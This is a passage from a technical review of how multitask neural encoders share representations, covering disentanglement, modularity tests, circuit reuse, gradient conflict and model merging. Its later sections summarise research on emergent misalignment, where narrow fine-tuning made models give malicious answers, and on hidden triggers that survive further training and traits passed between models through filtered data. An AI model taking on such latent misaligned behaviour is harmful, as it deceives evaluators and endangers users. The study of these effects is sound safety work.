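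The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and requires that, for every ordered pair of factors, some task uses the first and not the second. The company's three services would probably not meet this requirement. If the translator needs both verb tense and politeness while the other two services need neither, nothing forces the encoder to keep those two factors on separate axes. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without the requirement, training would separate groups of factors but leave the factors within some groups mixed.

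In an experiment on images of simple 3D scenes, heads with a sparsity penalty recovered the factors well even when the factors were strongly correlated. An alternative that assumed independent factors did much worse when they were correlated. But the result depended on the strength of the penalty, and the right strength can't be determined from accuracy on held-out data, because a mixed representation can predict just as well as a separated one. With real data, where nobody knows the true factors, the company would have to choose the penalty by some rule of thumb.

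### Tangled networks that perform well

Evidence on the other side comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two small networks that draw the same skull. The first is from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each image is drawn by a network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. For the second, the researchers gave the skull network's architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the skull, producing a picture that looks identical to the first.

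The networks behind them are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves seem to develop separately until the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the image in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call what the trained network learns a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network has several mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other.

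Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network only seemed disordered because it used unfamiliar axes. They looked at the network's activity along its main directions of variation, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still appeared disordered, while changing the evolved network's weights still had meaningful effects.

They also looked for signs of fracture in large models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. As the researchers acknowledge, GPT-4 may have learned one general procedure for adding, or enough separate procedures to cover the usual cases. The outputs alone don't show which, so this example is much weaker evidence than the skull.

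Their explanation for fracture would apply to joint training too. A model that learns arithmetic and calculus together needs arithmetic for the calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly, so it may develop a second, makeshift version of arithmetic. Similarly, training the encoder for both the keyboard corrector and the translator could lead it to represent grammar separately for each. This is speculation about the order of learning, and the skull experiment does not test it.

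More recent work found orderly representations where this account might lead us to expect fractured ones. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next token in artificial sequences. Five hidden processes generated each sequence, but every token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the vocabulary of 433 tokens revealed this. A network would need 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but only 10 to track each process separately. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and the processes occupied orthogonal subspaces. Larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

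When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on one another in a way that separate tracking could not capture, the networks still first learned to track them separately. They used more dimensions only later, as further training reduced the remaining error. So gradient descent on a single conventional objective can produce an orderly representation, at least when the data consist of nearly independent parts.

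### When each result should apply

Some of the disagreement arises because the papers study different properties. Vafidis and colleagues show what a classifier's hidden state must contain, while Kumar and colleagues look at how a network computes its output. An encoder could detect hostility in French by one mechanism and in English by another, but represent both results along the same direction. A linear probe would then find a single clear factor. The separate mechanisms would show only when someone intervened, such as by fine-tuning the encoder on English messages and finding that its handling of French had not improved. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly describes fractured representations as ones that match on observed outputs but differ under intervention.

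The number of tasks also differs, since the skull network had a single target image. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more. They think the network might at some point unify its treatment of symmetry, or might just become more fractured. They leave this experiment to future work, but it would test Shah's prediction more directly than the original skull network did.

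But the number of services is a poor measure of the number of tasks, because the translator makes a separate choice for each word and may constrain the encoder as much as thousands of yes-or-no questions would. A new service also helps only if it uses existing factors in a new combination. A second abuse classifier with a different threshold adds almost nothing, because its decision boundary is parallel to the first one's. A service that summarises legal contracts would increase the number of factors along with the number of tasks.

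Network width also limits these results. The experiments with known factors involved only a handful of them, in networks with more than enough dimensions to represent them all. Superposition becomes likely when an encoder has more factors to represent than dimensions. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to optimal classifiers, and an encoder that is too narrow cannot compute the correct probabilities for every task with linear heads. The theorem also assumes that every input has a value for every factor, whereas most features of language are absent from most messages, and that rarity makes superposition worthwhile.

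The boundaries of real tasks are unlikely to be flat. Whether a message is abusive may depend on hostility in one way between strangers and in another between friends who are joking. Vafidis and colleagues extend their argument to smooth boundaries that are approximately flat at the scale of the noise, and Johnston and Fusi still obtained clear representations with moderately curved ones. Tasks made of arbitrary exceptions would be more like the random grids. Ambiguous messages could play a role similar to noise if the company trained the classifier to give accurate probabilities for them. Training it only on clear cases would remove much of the information about distance from the boundary.

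On this evidence, Shah's prediction fails as a general rule about adding tasks. It could still hold for a large language encoder whose services each add many features of their own, because the experiments that found clearer representations did not test that case.

### Someone still has to name the factors

In the disentanglement experiments, the researchers created the data or chose data with known factors, so they had the first factor's true value for every input and could fit a probe for it. The company doesn't have these values. It would also need to know the factors before it could use the formula for $\mu$ to extract them, because the formula requires the matrix $C$, which describes each task's boundary in terms of the factors.

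The theorem doesn't single out one set of factors either. In the example, we could replace hostility and formality with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The point (0.2, −0.1) would become (0.071, 0.212), the boundaries would rotate to match, and all three probabilities would stay the same. The tasks determine the plane in which messages vary, but people have to decide which directions in it to name. Sparse heads can reduce this freedom, but the company would still have to work out what each coordinate means.

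To name a direction, someone has to look at the messages that score high and low on it, propose a meaning, and test that meaning on new messages. A direction that separates threats from friendly messages in the company's data might be tracking swearing. To find out, the company would need to test it on polite threats and friendly messages full of swear words.

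## Which parts of a trained network do several tasks share?

The answer depends on the size of the parts researchers compare. Even unrelated tasks appear to share most of what they use at the level of whole layers, but they can look much more separate at the level of single neurons or directions that span several neurons. The company needs to know which description fits its encoder if it wants to remove something without harming the corrector or the translator when only the abuse classifier uses it.

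The usual standard of evidence is double dissociation, which comes from research on brain damage: removing part A harms only task A, and removing part B harms only task B. Either result alone is much weaker evidence. If removing some neurons harms translation but not abuse detection, translation may just be more fragile, and removing almost anything might have had the same effect. Finding other neurons whose removal harms only abuse detection rules out that explanation.

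### Neurons that specialise

A quicker approach is to look for neurons whose activity varies in one task but not in another. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe a measure of this that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019, called fractional task variance. For neuron $i$ and tasks $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i) - \mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i) + \mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)},$$

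where $\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)$ is the variance of the neuron's activity across examples of task $A$. The value is 1 for a neuron that varies only in task $A$, −1 for one that varies only in task $B$, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues call a neuron specialised if the value is above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance in one task is more than three times its variance in the other.

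Saha and colleagues applied the measure to recurrent networks with 256 neurons that they had trained on 11 short tasks from Yang's study. Two of these tasks, Anti and DM1, have no computation in common. In Anti, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some of the networks used the softplus activation function, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, and others used tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Both kinds learned every task to more than 95% accuracy, but 74% of the neurons in the softplus network specialised in Anti or DM1, compared with 30% in the tanh network. According to Saha and colleagues, Yang's team had concluded from a similar difference that tanh networks lack modular structure.

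*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) offers another description of such networks, based on dynamical motifs. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern in how a network's activity changes over time, such as settling into a stable state that holds something in memory. Two tasks that both need memory could reuse the same motif, so they would share a process that may involve many neurons. Saha and colleagues credit this work with the hypothesis that tanh networks do have functional structure, but not one that lines up with individual neurons.

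The company would learn very little about its encoder from task variance. In Yang's design, part of the input specifies the task, so the hidden state differs between tasks. The company's three heads all read the same vector. If the three services processed the same messages, every neuron's task variance would be zero, however differently the heads used it. The measure would suit services that run on one model with different prompts, because the prompts change the hidden states. Even then, it shows only where activity varies, and a neuron's activity can vary without affecting the output.

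### Modules that cut across neurons

Functions can be separate even if every neuron contributes to all of them. In the earlier two-neuron example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees made both neurons respond to both threats and French. Silencing either neuron would then damage both functions. But a researcher can remove only the threat signal by rotating the vector back, setting its threat coordinate to zero, and then reapplying the 45-degree rotation.

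Saha and colleagues turned this idea into a general test. They multiply the hidden state by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$z = Qh(x) = [\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The first two blocks are for tasks $A$ and $B$, and the residual block $z_{\text{res}}$ holds everything else. The test comes in three versions, which allow progressively more freedom in choosing $Q$:

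- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it succeeds if different neurons serve the two tasks.
- A rotation can mix neurons but preserves lengths and angles, so it can separate functions that lie in perpendicular subspaces.
- A bounded invertible map can also stretch and skew the space, so the subspaces can meet at other angles. The bound limits the condition number, which is the largest factor by which the map stretches any direction divided by the smallest.

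The difference between the last two versions matters in the earlier example, where a threat has the direction (1, 0) and French has the direction (1, 1). Ordinary ablation of the threat also removes part of the French vector. A rotation preserves the angle between the two directions, so it cannot make them perpendicular and separate them cleanly. The invertible map that turns $(h_1, h_2)$ into $(h_1 - h_2,\ h_2)$ sends a threat to (1, 0) and French to (0, 1). Setting the first coordinate to zero and reversing the map then removes the threat and leaves French unchanged.

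The researchers find $Q$ by training it together with two linear readouts, one that must produce the correct output for task $A$ from $z_A$ alone and another that must do the same for task $B$ from $z_B$. This objective allows $z_A$ to also contain information needed for task $B$, so successful training does not guarantee a dissociation. To test for a dissociation, the researchers run the network on new trials. At every time step, they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, apply $Q^{-1}$ and let the network continue from the altered state.

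They summarise the result in a double-dissociation score:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the losses of accuracy on each task when the researchers remove its own block, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the losses when they remove the other task's block. The score is the smaller of the two intended losses, $s_A$ and $s_B$, minus the larger of the two collateral losses, $c_A$ and $c_B$. A perfect dissociation would approach 1.

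In one experiment, they trained ten tanh networks to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy display, depending on a cue, and used a linear map to find the blocks. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Block removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The weaker intended effect is the 31.4-point average loss on colour, and the worse side effect is the 3.6-point average loss when colour should have been unaffected. The difference gives a score of about 0.28. Complete separation would score only about 0.37, because a network that guesses is still right half the time, so reducing it to guessing lowers accuracy by about 37 points. No permutation or rotation that Saha and colleagues tried gave a score much above zero for these networks.

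The scores for Anti and DM1 show how much the result can depend on the choice of $Q$.

| How the researchers divided the hidden state | Softplus network | tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best permutation found | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A researcher who looked only at neurons would have concluded that the tanh network was not modular. But the search for $Q$ is imperfect. Every rotation is an invertible map, so the best invertible map must score at least as high as the best rotation. In the softplus network, though, the invertible map that the search found scored slightly lower than the rotation it found. A low score could therefore mean that the search missed a separation.

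The motion and colour networks also show why one direction may not be enough. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence. It explained 77% of the variance, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The equivalent direction for colour gave almost the same result. The separation appeared only when they removed larger blocks of dimensions, and the score levelled off at about 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions.

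### When tasks share a computation

Even the most flexible version of the test failed when one task contained the other. Saha and colleagues compared DM1 with a version that inserts a delay between the two stimuli, so the network has to remember the first. The best score they found was 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. Results were almost identical for a version of DM1 in which the network also has to ignore an irrelevant set of stimuli.

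These scores don't mean that the tasks share everything. Suppose a network performs the delayed task by adding memory to the comparison it uses in DM1. Removing the memory would harm only the delayed task, but nothing could harm DM1 alone, because the delayed task needs the comparison too. The formula takes the weaker of the two effects, so the score would be near zero even though the memory serves only one task. The company's services may well be similar. If the translator and the abuse classifier both have to work out who is doing what to whom, the company might find a part that only the translator needs but no part that only the classifier needs. It should therefore check each of the four accuracy changes as well as the score.

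Tasks may also share parts of a network when the score is high. Removing the residual block from the motion and colour networks lowered performance on each task by about 15 points. That block contains or supports something useful to both tasks, though Saha and colleagues could not tell how much of it is shared and how much is redundant.

Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could create a separation that was not there. They replaced each learned map for the motion and colour networks with 100 random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts in different directions, and the average score fell from 0.26 to 0.0009. When they instead shuffled the correct answers before learning the map, the average fell to 0.01. So flexibility alone did not produce the result.

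A linear separation can still be uninformative if researchers test for it in the layer that the output heads read. Suppose the company adds a spam filter, and that the filter and the abuse classifier each have a linear head that reads a single direction. Unless the two directions are parallel, an invertible map can put each one in its own block. Zeroing the abuse block would then make the classifier's output the same for every message and leave the spam filter's output unchanged, even if the two services shared all the processing in the layers below. The test is harder in the recurrent networks because all tasks use the same output neurons, and each alteration affects the computation at later time steps. The company could make its own test harder by ablating the blocks in an early layer and then running the remaining layers.

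### Vision and language models

The evidence is weaker for the larger, pretrained models. Saha and colleagues removed blocks only from the recurrent networks. In the pretrained models, they tested whether each block could retrieve the right kind of match. The abstract nevertheless says that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation".

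For language, the researchers gave each sentence two partners, one with the same meaning in different words and one with the same grammatical structure but a different meaning. They trained $Q$ so that sentences with the same meaning had similar vectors in a meaning block, and sentences with the same structure had similar vectors in a grammar block. They then looked for the nearest neighbours of new sentences in each block. With an invertible map, the meaning block in Pythia 410M, a small language model, was only 6% as accurate as the grammar block at finding a sentence with the same structure. The grammar block was 34% as accurate as the meaning block at finding a paraphrase. When the map could only reorder the neurons, these figures were 67% and 84%, so the blocks were much less distinct.

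The vision results were similar. In the image model Swin-Base, neighbours in the style block shared an image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was about 7 with a rotation and 1.1 with a permutation. But the method largely failed on the ResNet family of vision models, where the ratio stayed close to 1 even with an invertible map. Shuffling the content and style labels removed the effect.

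Retrieval shows that a linear map can separate two kinds of information, but like a probe, it does not show that the model uses them separately. A similar problem arose in the recurrent networks, where the motion direction predicted the evidence well but removing it had almost no effect. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest testing whether removing the content block impairs object recognition while sparing judgements about texture. Until someone runs such tests on language models, their method gives the company a reason to look for separate subspaces in its encoder, but no evidence that removing one would leave the other services intact.

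### Circuits in language models

Most work on sharing in language models has looked for circuits, the sets of components that carry out a particular task. These are usually attention heads and MLP blocks. An MLP block is the feed-forward part of a layer and contains thousands of neurons.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared how GPT-2 Medium performs two tasks. In indirect object identification, the model reads, for example, that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it has to continue with "Matthew". In the other task, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. To trace which attention heads affected the answer, they replaced the outputs of individual heads with the same heads' outputs on a different prompt.

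Of the 32 most important attention heads for either task, 25 were important for both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word into the answer. The tasks differ in the step between detecting and copying. In the names task, a few heads keep the copying heads from attending to the repeated name, while in the colours task, different heads determine which object the copying heads attend to.

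Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the shared heads worked in the same way in both tasks. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and the heads that should have suppressed wrong answers were active but not helping. Adjusting four heads to behave as they do in the task with names raised accuracy to 93.7%. The later copying heads also changed as expected from the first circuit. This is stronger evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap in heads, because the researchers used what they had learned from one task to improve the model's performance on the other.

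Later work on attention heads found more mixed results. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) searched Gemma-9B for small sets of heads that support judgements about grammar, arithmetic and arithmetic word problems. Grammar and arithmetic shared many weakly contributing heads, while arithmetic and word problems shared more of the important ones. Each task also had some very important heads that the others hardly used. The search scored heads by how well a simple classifier could separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final hidden state, so the model's own answers could depend on different heads.

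Neither study settles whether overlap is specific to related tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) addressed this by comparing six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

For every example, the researchers made a second prompt with a different answer and estimated how much each component contributed to the difference. The top 10% of components formed the circuit for that example. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of its 1,000 example circuits. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons instead of components, and used two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

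They wanted to know whether circuits are consistent, meaning that examples of one task use the same units, and whether they are specific to the task. For specificity, they measured

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B,$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit hurts it no more than removing another task's circuit does.

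| Measure | Method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in percentage points | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Components were consistent but barely specific, and neurons were the reverse. This held when Li and Subramani replaced the units' activity with an average value instead of zero. In the one model where they tested sparse autoencoder features, the features behaved much like neurons. There were exceptions to the pattern. For example, removing the neuron circuit for the names task did not change accuracy on that task.

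They also checked whether the components that only one of two tasks used were specific to that task. Mostly they were not, since removing them usually harmed other tasks at least as much. The exception was addition, where removing these components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

Circuits also vary with the method used to find them. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23. An auditor who found similar circuits in two services would have to check that the similarity didn't come from the method.

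### Why large units look shared

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. These were 14 MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and only 3 of its 672 attention heads.

A block counts as shared if two tasks each need something in it, even if they need different things. Each MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B has 8,192 neurons. If addition relied on 30 of them and the names task relied on a different 30, both circuits would include the block, and removing it would damage both tasks. Overlap can therefore look much larger when circuits are made up of whole components than when they are made up of neurons. In the study, the component circuit for addition had about 57 members and shared 26 of them (46%) with the average other task. Its neuron circuit had about 916 members and shared 51 (6%).

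Neuron circuits could lead to the opposite error, which is to miss what two tasks share. If both tasks use the same direction, and that direction is spread over thousands of neurons, the procedure may pick out different neurons for each task. The low consistency of neuron circuits suggests that something like this may happen even within a task. It also makes the circuits awkward to use. The company could remove a fixed list of neurons that often matter for detecting threats, but the list would omit most of the neurons that matter for any particular threat.

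The specificity of neurons in this study does not necessarily conflict with the finding that reordering neurons could not separate syntax from semantics, because the two studies looked at different parts of the model. Li and Subramani used the neurons inside MLP blocks, which have a privileged basis. Saha and colleagues used the representation in the second-to-last layer, averaged over all the tokens. If this came from the residual stream, as is usual, it has no privileged basis, so there is less reason to expect a function to line up with single neurons.

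### Reuse as a strength

Li and Subramani note that overlap is a defect only if circuits should be distinct. Training may produce general-purpose operations that many tasks use, and these may help a model generalise. For instance, a model can follow unfamiliar examples in a prompt, probably because it can apply the same operations for finding and linking information to new content. On this view, the shared components are worth studying in their own right, and removing overlap might make the model worse.

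The three attention heads that all six circuits share give this idea some support. The first puts most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that seems to have little to do with the content. The second splits its attention between that marker and the prompt, and in multiple-choice questions it attends to the answer labels. The third attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in the addition task and 47% on the names in the names task. It could be performing the same operation on different material. But Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, so what most of the shared core does is still unknown.

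Overlap alone doesn't show that two services use the same method, because the component they share may supply something every computation needs, such as information about word order. Unrelated tasks overlap too, which weakens the case for reading the 25 shared heads in GPT-2 Medium as a shared method. It does so only slightly, because most of the components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks, and Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads. Their repair experiment also tested more than overlap. The company could run a similar test by working out what a shared component does for the translator, predicting how a specific change to it would affect the abuse classifier, and making the change to check the prediction.

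## Can a change made for one service affect the others?

A change made for one service can affect the others if it alters weights they share. The company might update its encoder to help the abuse classifier catch a new kind of threat, and then find that the translator has got worse. Training a model on one narrow task can also change how it behaves on tasks that seem unrelated. Services can affect one another even when nobody changes the encoder, because each one receives information it doesn't need and any flaw in the encoder reaches all of them. Engineers can reduce each of these effects, but a measure that reduces one may not reduce another.

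### Updates that help one service and harm another

The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In an encoder with only two weights, the gradient might be (3, 1) for service 1 and (−1, 1) for service 2. Lowering the second weight would help both services, but lowering the first would help service 1 and harm service 2.

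For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, each service's loss changes by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is its gradient. A step of size 0.01 for service 1 alone changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.01), so service 2's loss changes by

$$(-1)(-0.03) + (1)(-0.01) = 0.02.$$

| Gradient the step follows | Change in service 1's loss | Change in service 2's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1 alone, (3, 1) | −0.10 | +0.02 |
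| Service 2 alone, (−1, 1) | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| The sum, (2, 2) | −0.08 | 0 |

Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative. Here it is −2, so a small training step for either service alone makes the other worse. Joint training follows the sum of the two gradients. In this case, service 1 improves by a fifth less than it would alone, and service 2 neither improves nor gets worse.

Joint training does not always protect the weaker party, however. If the company counted service 1's errors twice as heavily, the sum would be (5, 3), and service 2's loss would rise by 0.02 again. One remedy is to remove the part of service 1's gradient that opposes service 2's:

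$$g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2 = (3,1) + (-1,1) = (2,2).$$

A small step along the result leaves service 2's average loss on the company's examples unchanged, however heavily the company weights service 1. A larger step could change it. Even with a small step, the translator's French could improve and its Turkish get worse while its average loss stays the same.

All of this assumes that the company knows which services use the encoder. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on Google's experience, warns about "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without its owners knowing. It also describes a principle called "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which holds that altering one input to a learned system can change how the system uses all the others. Even an improvement to the encoder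 can make a service worse. Suppose the encoder has always exaggerated the hostility of messages in capital letters, and the classifier's head has learned to compensate. If the company corrects the encoder but leaves the head alone, the classifier will start to underestimate threats in capitals.

As remedies, Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access so that nobody can use the output without declaring it, and keeping a frozen version until someone has vetted its replacement. A frozen encoder stops updates for one service from reaching the others, but it goes out of date, and the company may have to maintain several versions at once.

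The company could also train the new encoder to work with the old heads. In backward-compatible training, the old heads stay fixed and their errors count towards the new encoder's loss. This protects only the information those heads use, and the loss leaves out any service that uses the encoder's vectors without having declared it. Alternatively, the company could fit a function that converts new vectors into approximations of the old ones, but this can't restore information that the new encoder has dropped. Either way, the company would still need to test the new version with every service.

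Per-service adapters offer a cleaner separation. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and gives service $t$ the matrix

$$W_t = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}B_tA_t,$$

where $B_t$ and $A_t$ are thin matrices that training adjusts, $r$ is their shared inner dimension, called the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Retraining the translator's adapter cannot change the classifier's output at all. But the services no longer share a hidden state after the first adapted layer, so the company has to run the rest of the encoder separately for each one.

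To avoid that drawback, developers sometimes add together the weight changes for several tasks and run a single merged model, which brings the conflict back. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, merged four copies of the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B they had trained for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and safety. With simple weighted addition, the merged model solved none of the programming problems and averaged 15.45 out of 100 across seven tests. Their method rewrites the weight changes in selected layers as sparse features, and averages features that tasks have in common instead of adding them twice. It scored 36.48, compared with 33.70 for the best alternative.

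That average includes some losses for the new method, which scored 50.55 on safety while one of the alternatives scored 61.05. In a merge of three tasks in the larger Qwen2.5-7B, simple addition came within a point of the new method. The two experiments differ in model size and choice of tasks, so they don't show which of these made the merge in the smaller model so much harder.

### Narrow training with broad effects

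A company can look for gradient conflict between tasks that it measures, but emergent misalignment is harder to anticipate because the harm appears in behaviour that nobody was training or, in many cases, testing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Later work from Betley's group reports that it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

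The misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions that Betley's team had selected for interesting behaviour, but only 6% of responses to 48 questions chosen in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) take this difference as a sign of selection effects. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect. In the original tests, models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not show it either. So the flaws in the code were not enough by themselves, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant supplied them without being asked.

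Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of the misalignment in the shared representation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer and compared how strongly its 2.1 million features activated before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most and added each one's direction to the original model's hidden states to see which produced misaligned answers. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

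Their explanation is that the model learned to represent such characters in its original training. Strengthening one of them makes insecure code more likely, which fine-tuning rewards, but the same direction also affects answers about money or medicine. The sharing described in the previous section therefore carries a risk, because training can easily change a feature that many tasks use, and the change can harm the other tasks. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence consistent with this. Narrow fine-tuning shifted hidden states on both training prompts and unrelated test prompts, and the two sets of shifts lay in moderately to highly overlapping subspaces.

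Wang and colleagues produced the same effect without insecure code, by training on bad advice in eight areas, including law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

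But many models don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after training on the insecure code with both seeds. Three more showed the effect with one seed. The training data matter as well as the model's size. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 from zero to 40.7%.

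That experiment also shows a limit of the check suggested earlier, in which the company applies an old probe after retraining to see whether the code has moved. Adding a direction for honesty from the original Llama model to the misaligned one brought the rate down to between 20% and 25%, so the old direction evidently still worked. An encoder can therefore keep much of its code and still behave very differently, and an old probe that continues to score well would not reveal the change.

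Developers seem able to undo or prevent the damage easily. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the measured misalignment from a model, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. By stopping training early, they avoided the misalignment and kept an average of 93% of what the models had learned about the task.

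Such repairs may hold only for the prompts that developers test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked it to format them as Python strings. Fine-tuning afterwards on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove this conditional effect either. The educational examples also had a hidden effect, which appeared in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

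When several services share one model, prompts for one service may contain cues that tests of another never include. Suppose a company fine-tunes its shared model to write threats, so that its abuse classifier has more examples to learn from. The company could then test general conversation, find nothing wrong, and miss a change that appears only when the translator receives a message formatted like those examples.

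The experiments don't show that ordinary training of the abuse classifier would have a similar effect, because they trained models to produce bad answers, whereas the classifier learns to label bad messages correctly. However, harmless data are not guaranteed to be safe. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work in which training on outdated bird names shifted a model's apparent identity. It also records the objection to this line of research that real training rarely consists of one narrow kind of data, and that mixing in ordinary data would be more realistic. Given the results on mixtures, I expect that adding ordinary data would reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

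Separate adapters would confine the damage to the service whose adapter the company had trained. They would not protect that service, and they would leave the persona features in the base model, where the next round of training could strengthen them. Restricting outputs also helps. A classifier that returns one probability cannot give dangerous advice, although the probability could still be wrong. The company could monitor features to find a change before it shows up in behaviour. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature strengthen when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though their tests found no misalignment at that level. Crosscoders, which a later section covers, are another way to compare versions.

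### Traits that pass through training data

If the company gives each service its own copy of the model and then uses text from one copy to train another, a trait can still pass between them, even though they no longer share weights. In an experiment on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a properly formatted number and trained a "student" on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

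The usual explanation depends on a common starting model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short version. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start with, and let the teacher's be $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a direction of length one and $\varepsilon$ is the distance the teacher has moved. If training on the numbers changes the student's weights by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

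$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta\cdot\Delta.$$

When $\delta\cdot\Delta$ is positive and the step is small enough, this is negative, so the student moves towards the teacher. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves it partly along $\Delta$, the direction that created the preference for cats. There is no reason to expect a student with unrelated weights to respond in the same way, and Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between models with independent starting points.

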